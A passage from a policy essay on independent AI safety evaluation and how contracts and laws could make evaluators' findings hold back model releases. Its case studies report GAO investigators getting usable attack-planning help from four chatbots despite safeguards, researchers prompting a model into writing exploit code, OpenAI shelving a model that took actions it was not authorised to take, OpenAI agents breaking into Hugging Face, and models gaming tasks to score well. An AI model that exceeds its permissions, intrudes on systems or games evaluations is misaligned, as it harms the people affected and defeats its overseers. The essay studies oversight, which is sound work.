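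The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, got less definite answers. In spring 2026, its investigators covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They randomly assigned two to a plot involving an explosive device and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid. Safeguards on all four platforms reacted, with responses that included refusals and account suspensions, but the investigators still got usable information from each within 12 hours of testing. They also drew on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, which GAO judged largely viable.

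All four developers sent written responses describing their work to strengthen safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Anthropic objected that the tests captured one moment, involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between platforms, and GAO agreed. OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused many requests and asked where some details in the plans had come from. GAO replied that ChatGPT had eventually supplied information that someone could use in an attack.

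GAO finished its report on 16 October and released it on 18 November. It withheld the prompts and did not identify the platforms in its detailed findings. This was sensible while the weaknesses might still exist, but it prevents readers from matching any company's promised improvements to the flaw they are supposed to fix. GAO still has its prompts and could run them again. If the old methods no longer worked on a given platform, GAO could briefly say so without revealing anything dangerous, and that would be more useful than the four letters.

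### The order against Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, an outside finding led Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Claude Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which imposes export controls on a single company. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic then needed a licence before it could give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to verify its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide.

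Anthropic then trained a new classifier to detect and block the technique from Amazon's report. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reported that the testing centre reviewed the safeguards before the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day. This is the only one of the five cases in which an outsider is known to have tested the fix before the model's public return.

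Even here, the public evidence is second-hand. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* states that the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, the centre's verdict is little evidence of how much the repair improved them. Readers could settle the question if the centre published its results, but in November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre, since renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials also said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

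CyberScoop reported that Anthropic said the classifier would block the techniques "99.9%" of the time. That figure covers only the reported techniques, and the протection it offers depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and about a 63% chance in 1,000, unless Anthropic suspended the account first. Anthropic also expects the classifier to flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

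The order shows that a government can force a response within weeks, but it is a poor example of evaluation leading to action. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that officials never used a systematic evaluation to determine that Fable 5 was more dangerous than other models. They acted after Amazon alerted them to one flaw, and they treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 differently although Third Way considers its capabilities similar. Amazon sells access to Claude and has invested in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. If a private tip can take a model offline, rival developers have a motive to supply one and might have more reason to exaggerate.

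Fable 5 was also already on sale, so the order interrupted a release rather than delaying one. The closest case in 2026 to an outside delay before release was OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The US government asked OpenAI to limit the model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), and OpenAI offered it to selected organisations first. As far as is publicly known, an evaluator's finding did not prompt that restriction. No developer appears to have announced in 2026 that it postponed a release because of an external evaluator's result.

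### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because, in the company's own tests, the model sometimes did things it was not authorised to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters on 28 September 2026. OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October.

The people who found this problem worked for the company that could act on it. They had the model for as long as they needed and did not have to persuade OpenAI that an outsider's test was realistic. An external evaluator with four business days might have missed the behaviour or reported it too late. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and it had paused training of its latest models days before. Without that pressure, the same result might not have stopped the release.

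The case shows that a developer will sometimes accept a costly delay on safety grounds. It doesn't show how often developers release models despite problems found in internal tests, since the public would seldom hear about those problems. Because OpenAI found the fault itself, no outside evaluator had a test to judge whether a later version had fixed it.

By early December, outside testers had access to a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up that says it funds its public evaluations independently, measured how often models exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model tested, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. This is encouraging, but a model that never cheats on a task may still exceed its permissions to complete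 it. To verify the repair, an outside evaluator would have to run the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

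## Writing release conditions that hold

An external evaluator that had found the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra could only have reported it. To affect the release, the evaluator would have needed a release condition in its engagement agreement, which is a term that makes the release depend on the evaluation. Such terms seem to be rare. Apollo Research's November agreement with OpenAI, according to the summary Mowshowitz quotes, covers reports, redactions and what staff tell the evaluators, but gives Apollo no say over a release.

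### Six forms of release condition

The table lists six forms in rising order of force, with time limits that would suit the invented case.

| Form | Trigger | Who judges whether it is met | Time limit | Appeal | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Any adverse finding | The evaluator | None | None needed | Ignoring it, or choosing a more lenient evaluator next time |
| Written answer before release | Any adverse finding in a written report | The evaluator | The developer answers within 5 business days | The evaluator can publish its objections to the answer | An answer that commits the developer to nothing |
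| Hold that expires | A result beyond an agreed threshold | The evaluator | 10 business days | An outside reviewer decides within 3 business days | Waiting out the hold without repairing anything |
| Hold until a retest | A result beyond an agreed threshold | The evaluator, which also runs the retest | The evaluator retests within 5 business days of receiving the repaired model | A second evaluator repeats the disputed test | Fixing only the reported examples, or renaming the model |
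| Panel review | A serious finding that no threshold covers, or a dispute over a hold | A majority of three independent members | 10 business days | The panel reconsiders once if new evidence appears | Appointing friendly members, or releasing in stages while the panel sits |
| Veto | A judgement that the remaining risk is unacceptable | Whoever holds the veto | None | An arbitrator checks whether the holder acted honestly and followed the procedure | Using the model internally, or ending the agreement |

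Apollo Research's warning about Claude Opus 4 was advice. An evaluator can give advice on fairly weak evidence, because a mistaken warning does the developer little harm.

A duty to answer is only slightly stronger, but it rules out silence. The Belfer Center researchers reported that most serious findings received no response. Under this duty, an executive would have to state in writing whether the company accepts each finding, what it will change and by when. Writing the answer takes a few hours and need not delay anything, so every agreement should include the duty. A developer can still send an answer with no substance, but the evaluator can publish it next to the finding.

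A hold that expires gives the developer time to make a repair but doesn't require one. In the invented case, the evaluator reports a hazard on day 28 that takes 15 business days to repair and retest. A ten-day hold that starts on the planned release date ends on day 40, three days before the repair would be finished, and the developer may then release the model with the hazard still in it. But the hold does reduce how much the developer can save by not waiting for the repair. On day 28, waiting would cost $260 million. By day 40, the developer has already lost $200 million of that, so waiting costs only another $60 million.

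If the hold ends only after a retest, the developer gains nothing by waiting it out. But a slow or stubborn evaluator could then block a repaired model for weeks, so the evaluator needs a deadline too, and a second evaluator should take over if the first misses it. Some hazards may be impossible to repair. A panel would then have to decide whether the developer can release the model with restrictions.

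A veto gives an evaluator the most power, but it also gives the developer the most reason to pressure the evaluator. If a frank report could block a release worth $100 million a week, the developer would have far more reason to replace the evaluator. If the invented evaluator's chance of losing access rose from 20% to 60%, the expected cost of reporting frankly would triple to $1.8 million. An evaluator that the developer chose should therefore not hold a veto alone. A panel is a better choice, provided the two sides appoint its members before testing begins and the developer cannot remove them.

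### When a hold is worth its cost

A two-week hold costs the hypothetical developer $200 million, and the evaluator's fee is $1 million. A clause that makes the developer forfeit the fee, or pay damages of the same size, would not deter it from releasing early, because it would still be $199 million better off. If the developer saw only an even chance that anyone would enforce the clause, the damages would have to exceed $400 million to deter it.

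Whether the hold is a good idea in the first place depends on how likely the finding is to be right. A hold pays when:

(chance that the finding is right) × (harm that the hold avoids) > cost of the hold

If the finding has a 10% chance of being right, the harm avoided must exceed $2 billion to justify waiting. At 50% the figure falls to $400 million, and at 90% to about $222 million. Only the harm that waiting prevents counts, so if the repair would remove half of the danger, the total harm at stake must be twice as large.

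By this test, a one-in-ten chance that a model would help someone start an epidemic easily justifies a two-week hold, but a certainty that it sometimes gives bad tax advice probably does not. Holds should therefore cover a short list of severe hazards. The $200 million is the developer's loss, not society's. Some of it goes to competitors who serve their customers just as well, but users lose two weeks of the model's benefits.

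If each finding has a 10% chance of being right, ten holds will cost $2 billion and, on average, catch one real hazard; the other nine will be false alarms. Developers would soon stop inviting an evaluator with that record. A quick check by a second team can greatly reduce the cost. Suppose the second team spends two business days repeating each of the ten tests, at a cost of $400 million in delay, and confirms the real hazard and one of the nine false alarms. Holding those two releases for the remaining eight days costs $320 million, which brings the total to $720 million instead of $2 billion. The second team might miss the real hazard, so it should be able to shorten a hold only if it has had the same access as the first.

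The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of tests. If an evaluator runs 20 independent tests on a safe model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly crossing its threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Reducing that overall chance to about 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.25% per test. An agreement under which any failed test triggers a hold can therefore delay safe models much more often than the error rate of each test suggests.

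The parties should fix the thresholds before testing begins, because on day 28, with $20 million at stake each day, they will not agree on how many successful attacks are too many. A clause might set the trigger at usable help on 3 of 100 agreed weapons tasks with the safeguards on. But a developer can train a model until it gives usable help on only 2, and no list of thresholds will include a danger that nobody had thought of. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a similar reason for asking developers to make "a strong argument" for safety: the company cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a line. A contract can use thresholds to trigger the hold automatically for known hazards and leave anything else to the panel.

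### Renaming, staged release and internal use

A developer can keep the wording of a hold and still defeat its purpose, so the definitions matter as much as the trigger. These four would cover the likely evasions:

1. "The model" means the version that failed, any version that the developer makes from it by further training, and any other model that scores within an agreed margin of it on the same capability tests, whatever its name.
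2. "Release" means access for anyone outside the company, apart from evaluators and a fixed number of organisations that the panel has approved. It also includes use by the company's own staff for anything except testing and repair.
3. A hold continues if the agreement ends or the developer hires another evaluator. The new evaluator receives the finding and takes over the retest.
4. A successful retest clears only the version tested. The clearance lapses if the developer makes one of the changes that the agreement lists as significant.

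The second definition allows staged release because staging is sometimes the best response to a finding. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers before extending them to defenders, so some people could use the model to fix software while most could not use it to attack. Staging becomes a way to evade the release condition when the group keeps growing. A cap of, say, 20 organisations prevents that, and the panel can raise the cap.

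Internal use is harder to police. A complete ban would stop the developer from repairing the model, but if testing is exempt, staff could label much of their ordinary work "testing". Anthropic, for example, has set itself a rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, although safety work is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company draws the line between the two kinds of research and that nobody outside is known to check it. An embedded evaluator with access to the usage logs could check it.

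Definition 3 addresses a developer choosing a lenient evaluator within one release, but not before the next. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. If every qualified evaluator insisted on the same hold, a developer would gain less by switching. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to state their assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions are no longer true, which is the purpose of definition 4.

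### What a court would enforce

In contract law, a condition precedent is an event that must happen before a duty arises. For instance, a buyer's duty to pay for a house may depend on a satisfactory survey. This works because the seller needs the buyer's money. A developer needs nothing from its evaluator to release a model, so calling a retest "a condition precedent to release" achieves little by itself. The agreement must also contain the developer's promise not to release the model without the retest.

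Conditions precedent are more useful in the developer's contracts with companies whose cooperation it needs. A cloud platform could agree to sell the model only after receiving a certificate that no hold is in force, and large customers could make their payments depend on the same certificate. If half of the hypothetical developer's revenue passed through such contracts, breaking a two-week hold would gain it $100 million instead of $200 million, without anyone having to go to court. The platform also benefits from the sale, so the contract should not let it waive the certificate requirement.

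Agreed damages face two obstacles, the size of the sum and the rule against penalties. In *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a sum payable for breach is an unenforceable penalty if it is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in performance. American courts generally ask whether the sum is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and how hard that loss is to prove. The hypothetical evaluator would be claiming more than $200 million for a breach that cost it nothing, so an American court would probably refuse to enforce the clause. An English court might accept that the evaluator has a legitimate interest in public safety, but relying on this would be unwise.

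The parties could instead let the developer choose between observing the hold and paying a fixed price into a fund for safety research. In English law, the rule against penalties covers only payments for a breach, so the price of a permitted choice can fall outside it, unless a judge decides that the choice is a disguised penalty. But the developer would then have reason to pay whenever a hold would cost it more than the price. A price of $250 million would deter it from skipping a ten-day hold, which costs it $200 million, but not a 15-day hold, which costs it $300 million.

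The deeper problem is that the evaluator loses nothing if the developer releases a model despite a hold. Contract damages normally compensate the party that received the promise, and the people a dangerous model would injure are not parties to the agreement. The evaluator may therefore win its case but receive only a nominal sum.

A court order looks more promising, because judges are more willing to stop someone from doing what they promised not to do than to supervise a complicated task. Judges also ask whether damages would be an adequate remedy, and an evaluator that would receive almost nothing can fairly argue that they would not. In the United States, however, the evaluator would usually have to show that it would suffer irreparable harm itself, which is difficult for an organisation that has lost nothing. It would also have only days to act. A claimant who wants an urgent order normally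 has to give security, or in England promise to pay, to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. An evaluator with a budget of $8 million could not give a meaningful guarantee with $200 million at stake, although a judge can ask for less.

The developer can make the hold easier to enforce by accepting in the agreement that damages would be inadequate, consenting to a court order and giving up its right to security. A judge does not have to follow such a clause but may well give it weight. Because the evaluator may be very reluctant to sue its client, the agreement can also give someone else the right to enforce the hold, such as a foundation that can pay for litigation and does not hope for future work from the developer. Both English and American law allow this if the parties make their intention clear.

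### Drug trial boards and building certifiers

Two older arrangements show how an outsider's judgement can stop an expensive project.

A data safety monitoring board is a small group of doctors and statisticians who examine the results of a drug trial while it is still running. The company's own staff usually cannot see which patients received the drug. The board recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. Companies normally make the decision themselves, but they take the board's advice very seriously. On 2 December 2006, the board for a large trial of torcetrapib, a heart drug from Pfizer, recommended stopping. In the trial, 82 patients who took the drug with a statin had died, compared with 51 who took the statin alone. Pfizer announced the same day that it was ending the trial and the drug's development, on which it had reportedly spent about $800 million.

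The board's advice had this effect because ignoring it would have had serious consequences for Pfizer. The company could not sell the drug without approval from regulators, who would have learned of the deaths. Doctors would have refused to keep giving it to patients, and lawyers would have sued. An AI developer that ignores an evaluator usually faces much weaker consequences, so copying the board without the surrounding law would leave out the more important part.

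The boards' procedures transfer better. Before the results arrive, the company and the board agree on a written charter that sets when the board will meet and how strong the evidence must be. Statisticians insist on this because trials have the same false-alarm problem as AI tests. If researchers test a trial's data five times, at the usual 5% level each time, they have about a 14% chance of finding an effect that does not exist. So boards often demand much stronger evidence at an early look. An AI panel could similarly require more certainty for a long hold than for a short one. But it would have less evidence, because a trial compares deaths in two groups of patients, while an evaluator has to predict harm before it happens.

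Building contracts are closer to the developer-pays model. The owner of a new building hires and pays an architect or engineer, who certifies how much the builder has earned and when the work is complete. The builder is paid based on these certificates, so the person deciding between the two sides works for one of them. English courts have addressed this by requiring certifiers to act fairly. In *Hickman v Roberts* (1913), an architect held back certificates on the owners' instructions, and the House of Lords ruled that the owners could not refuse payment because the certificates were missing. In *Sutcliffe v Thackrah* (1974), it held that an architect who certifies carelessly can be liable to the client.

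A rule like that in *Hickman* would suit a release agreement well. A developer that has put pressure on the evaluator should not be able to rely on the evaluator's clearance. It is less clear that the evaluator should be liable for carelessness. If wrongly imposing a hold could lead to a $200 million claim, few evaluators would impose one. The agreement should protect the evaluator from liability for honest mistakes but leave it liable for dishonesty.

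British construction law also has a useful method for settling disputes quickly. Under a 1996 statute, either side can take a disagreement to an adjudicator, who normally decides within 28 days. Both sides must comply with the decision straight away, even if they later challenge it in court. A developer could not wait 28 days, but it should likewise comply with a hold while disputing it, because developers would have a reason to appeal every hold if appealing suspended it.

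Certification works largely because a builder who doesn't get a certificate loses money and will fight for it. A developer has the same motive to challenge a wrongful hold, but nobody has that motive to challenge a wrongful clearance unless customers, insurers or a named enforcer have a stake in the outcome.

### Release rules in developers' own frameworks

Developers already stop work based on their own tests. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability. Models with "Critical" capability, which could open new routes to severe harm, also need safeguards during development. An internal safety group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation, but management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

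These rules had visible effects in August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The wording of that trigger is worth copying because OpenAI did not have to wait for proof of danger. It designated the model Critical only weeks later. OpenAI also held back a large training run until 28 August, when new safety requirements were in place (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president, as saying that staff could not proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements.

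OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra adds "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". This is a real gate, because work can't go ahead until the evaluation finishes, and it covers internal use, which many release conditions would miss. But OpenAI writes the requirements, runs the process and decides whether the model has passed. It promised to work with government agencies and safety organisations on testing Astra's capabilities, but none of these announcements allows an outside result to block the model's use. A modest improvement would be to let an external evaluator check each blocking evaluation and sign the result. OpenAI already accepts the delay that such a gate can cause, so the extra burden would be small.

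Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. The February 2026 version dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A later revision clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic (2026) lists the changes), but outsiders cannot hold it to a pause that is optional.

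*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led the rewrite, argues that the old commitment was never as firm as it looked. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar promises. This is a fair point about the text, but it also shows that a promise offers little protection when its maker can rewrite it. An engagement agreement offers more protection because neither side can change it alone.

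Under the new policy, Anthropic aims to have outsiders review its risk reports, and since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the reviewers. But a critical review does not appear to delay anything. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz identifies points at which the chief executive, another senior officer, the board or the trust could stop a large advance in capabilities, but reads the policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". GovAI, a research organisation, is more forgiving in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

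Anthropic has since delayed some work voluntarily. In November, Amodei wrote that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, and had limited internal use of one model while testing continued (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026)). The six-week delay in that headline is a separate one, to the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building the next model, according to Amodei's post, which appears in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

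Voluntary delays like these are hard to verify. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. It accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. The embedded METR team could verify the delay by confirming both dates, if Anthropic let it publish them.

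### Holding back alone

Anthropic makes a serious argument for dropping its pledge. It says that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the developer that paused will lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and says it cannot commit unilaterally to the measures it recommends for the whole industry.

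The argument is strong against an open-ended pause in development but considerably weaker against a two-week hold on one release, because the developer can keep training, doing research and selling its older models during the hold. Tech Trenches cites Amodei's statement that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. Anthropic still stayed at the frontier. A smaller company with one product and little cash might not survive the same delay.

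A hold costs a developer less when its rival has signed the same terms. Suppose $60 million of the $100 million that the hypothetical developer loses in each week of a hold goes to a rival. If the rival is bound by the same terms and its models fail equally often, the developer wins back during the rival's holds about as much as it loses to the rival during its own. Over several releases, a two-week hold then costs each of them about $80 million on average instead of $200 million. For a finding with a 10% chance of being right, the smallest harm that justifies a hold falls from $2 billion to $800 million. A developer whose models fail less often than its rival's would lose even less, which gives both a reason to find hazards early.

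Some commitments in Anthropic's policy apply only where the company can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. Tech Trenches described an earlier pledge of this kind as one "that never has to be kept", arguing that some rival will always refuse. That may not always be true, since a law or a dominant customer might one day get every developer to take part, but any pledge that requires unanimity risks never taking effect.

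OpenAI's framework takes the opposite approach. Its requirements apply from the beginning, but OpenAI may adjust them if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that this does not increase the overall risk. This is a better starting point for a contract because the hold binds until a competitor makes such a release. However, the developer decides whether that has happened, and every developer can find a rival that it considers careless. A release agreement should give that decision to the panel. It should also limit the consequence, for example by letting the panel halve a hold but not cancel it, because a competitor's recklessness makes a delay more expensive without making the developer's own model safer.

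Developers cannot simply agree among themselves to delay their products, because many agreements between rivals are suspect under competition law. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. It is safer for each developer to sign its own agreement with an evaluator on published standard terms, without exchanging release dates with its rivals. This still carries some risk, since a court can treat parallel contracts as one agreement if the companies knew they were acting together.

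### Who has to prove what

Some people who worry about extinction from AI object to the whole approach. They argue that evaluation lets a company go ahead until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. In their view, when leading experts disagree about whether a technology could kill everyone, the company should have to prove that it is safe. They add that evaluators cannot supply that proof, since the British institute itself says that it does not aim to designate any system as safe. They also argue that when tests find nothing, they reassure the public and draw talent away from campaigns for binding law.

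Much of this is right about current practice. Advice, a duty to answer and an automatic hold all allow release by default. They take effect only if someone finds a problem, and a rushed evaluation may miss it. Mowshowitz, who supports third-party testing, similarly complains that the tests have no "teeth".

A release condition can instead put the burden on the developer, who must argue that the model is acceptably safe and have an outside panel accept that argument before release. If the evaluation is incomplete, the developer cannot release the model. The hold until a retest already works this way after a finding, because the developer has to show that the repair succeeded. Anthropic's policy partly does this. It asks for "a strong argument" and says that third parties should ideally judge whether such arguments are adequate, but until they do, Anthropic judges its own.

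Critics who want proof beyond doubt would not accept this, because no amount of testing can show that a model will never cause a disaster. Applied literally, their standard amounts to a ban, which some of them openly favour, but a developer would refuse to sign a voluntary contract that imposed one. A workable alternative to a ban is to reverse the burden of proof only for the gravest hazards. If neither the developer nor the evaluator can rule out that a model would give substantial help with a biological weapon, the developer holds the model back. For lesser hazards, the developer can release the model unless the evaluator shows a problem.

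The claim that evaluators hold back regulation is harder to assess, because nobody can observe how many laws would have passed without them. Evaluators may also make regulation more feasible. A legislature that wanted to require proof of safety would need people who could examine the proof and methods for doing so, and most of the few organisations with either are now working under voluntary agreements.

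## What the law requires and what it leaves to contract

An engagement agreement binds only a developer that chooses to sign one. Lawmakers have begun to require some outside scrutiny, but no American law on AI auditing lets an outsider's finding block a release. European law allows regulators to take a model off the market, though usually only after the developer has decided to release it. The table compares the main instruments on five questions.

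| Instrument | Who must be evaluated? | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who receives the report? | Can a finding stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk, which may test the models themselves | The developer, or the Commission for its own evaluations | The developer, for its own tests | The Commission, on request | Yes, if the Commission restricts or withdraws the model |
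| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed it, with two exceptions | The developer | Left to the parties | The developer and the Commission | Only if the developer judges the risk unacceptable |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, every year from 2028 | The developer | The developer | The developer, with redacted copies for the state and the public | No |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Whoever orders the audit | Whoever orders it, including the company under assessment | Left to the parties | No |
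| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Whoever orders the audit | Left to the parties | The audited company | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody has to hire an outsider | The developer, if it uses one | Left to the parties | Left to the parties, though the developer publishes a summary | No |
| White House accord | The six signatories, voluntarily | The company | Unstated | A committee of the company's board | Not directly |

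### The European Union

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2025, these developers have had to evaluate their models and try to break the safeguards, but the Act lets their own staff do the work.

The Code of Practice provides for outside evaluation, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. A company that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, must show compliance by other means. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, unless one of two exceptions applies. The first covers a model that is at least as safe, for that risk, as one that has already been through the full process. The second covers a developer that searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. That developer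 must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is reasonable because there are shortages of evaluators, but a developer could also qualify for it by offering terms that no careful evaluator would accept. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a proper search. In the invented case, a call that opened when the candidate was ready would take up 20 of the 30 business days before release. A standing agreement with an evaluator avoids both problems.

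The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can also investigate a systemic risk after a warning from its scientific panel. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the invented developer had yearly sales of $30 billion, the maximum fine would be $900 million, more than four times the cost of a two-week hold.

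These powers are strong but slow. Signatories must generally give the Commission their report on a model by the time they release it, and they can release it without waiting for a reply. An engagement agreement can address this delay by requiring that the evaluator's findings go to the Commission's AI Office as soon as the evaluator confirms them.

### Illinois and the first American audit duty

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 7 July 2026. Latham & Watkins (2026) say that the law is modelled largely on earlier laws in California and New York, and that its audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats independent verification as the main addition to those earlier laws.

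The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ operations to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer published, but the developer may ban copying or require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises.

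The Illinois act requires an audit of whether a developer complied with its own published framework and the act's disclosure rules, but no developer will owe one until 2028. An auditor could satisfy the act by reading documents and interviewing staff, without prompting a model. So even after 2028, American developers will be free to release a model that no outsider has tested, unless the law changes again. Press reports in 2026 often stated that no law mandates third-party evaluation, and the audit's start date and scope explain the apparent conflict with the act.

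The audit is annual and not tied to model releases, so a developer could release a model in February and receive the auditor's criticism the following January. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions and must describe and justify them, but the act provides no outside reviewer to settle disputes and does not give the auditor a right to publish.

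The requirement that a large developer comply with its own safety framework could matter more to release decisions. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined, so if it copies a release condition from its engagement agreement into the framework, the attorney general can enforce that condition. This would solve the problem from the previous section, where the evaluator had a contract but no loss to sue over.

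The fines are too small to enforce the hold by themselves. They are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while skipping a two-week hold would save the hypothetical developer $200 million. The developer can also rewrite its framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons. It could therefore delete the hold on day 29, release the model on day 30 and publish its reasons weeks later. The engagement agreement should forbid changes to the copied condition without the evaluator's consent, so that deleting it would at least breach the contract.

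### California and New York

California's two laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 9 September 2026, regulate AI auditors but do not require anyone to hire them. Under SB 813, the text of which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must write criteria by January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations, the private bodies discussed earlier, and procedures for suspending them. These bodies may charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates" but may not accept contingent fees. The law expressly does not require anyone to get an audit to develop or deploy a model. These provisions are more modest than Sen. Jerry McNerney's description of his law, in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, as a sign that California is "taking the lead" on assessing AI's risks.

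AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Testing whether an unreleased model can help make a weapon would probably not count as such an audit, so METR or SecureBio could continue that work without registering.

Several of the law's rules are still worth copying into any engagement agreement:

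- The auditor may not have a business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.
- It may not judge its own work, including a control that it helped to design.
- Nobody on the audit may negotiate for a job with the company while the audit is under way.
- The report must describe what the auditor could not assess and where its access fell short.

California's rule on business relationships is broader than the Illinois ban on a "financial interest". Accenture's joint business with Anthropic might break the California rule even if neither company owned part of the other. California's rule on auditors taking jobs with the audited company became weaker during drafting. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, an auditor can start negotiating a job there the day after the audit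 ends, so any cooling-off period has to be written into the contract.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that prohibition and brought the act close to California's existing frontier AI law. Developers must publish a safety framework, explain how they assess catastrophic risk and report serious incidents. They must also disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but the act does not require them to use any.

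### The White House accord

The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the accord of 29 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord describes four layers of control: the company's safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

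Under the accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outsider is to assess whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". As in Illinois, this is closer to an audit of controls than an evaluation of a model. The board committee receives the outsider's reports and must make sure the company fixes any problems. No deadline applies, and a company could release the model first.

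The accord also lacks a common auditor and a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies will meet to agree on standards, so the audited firms will help decide what the audit covers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the accord creates no regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

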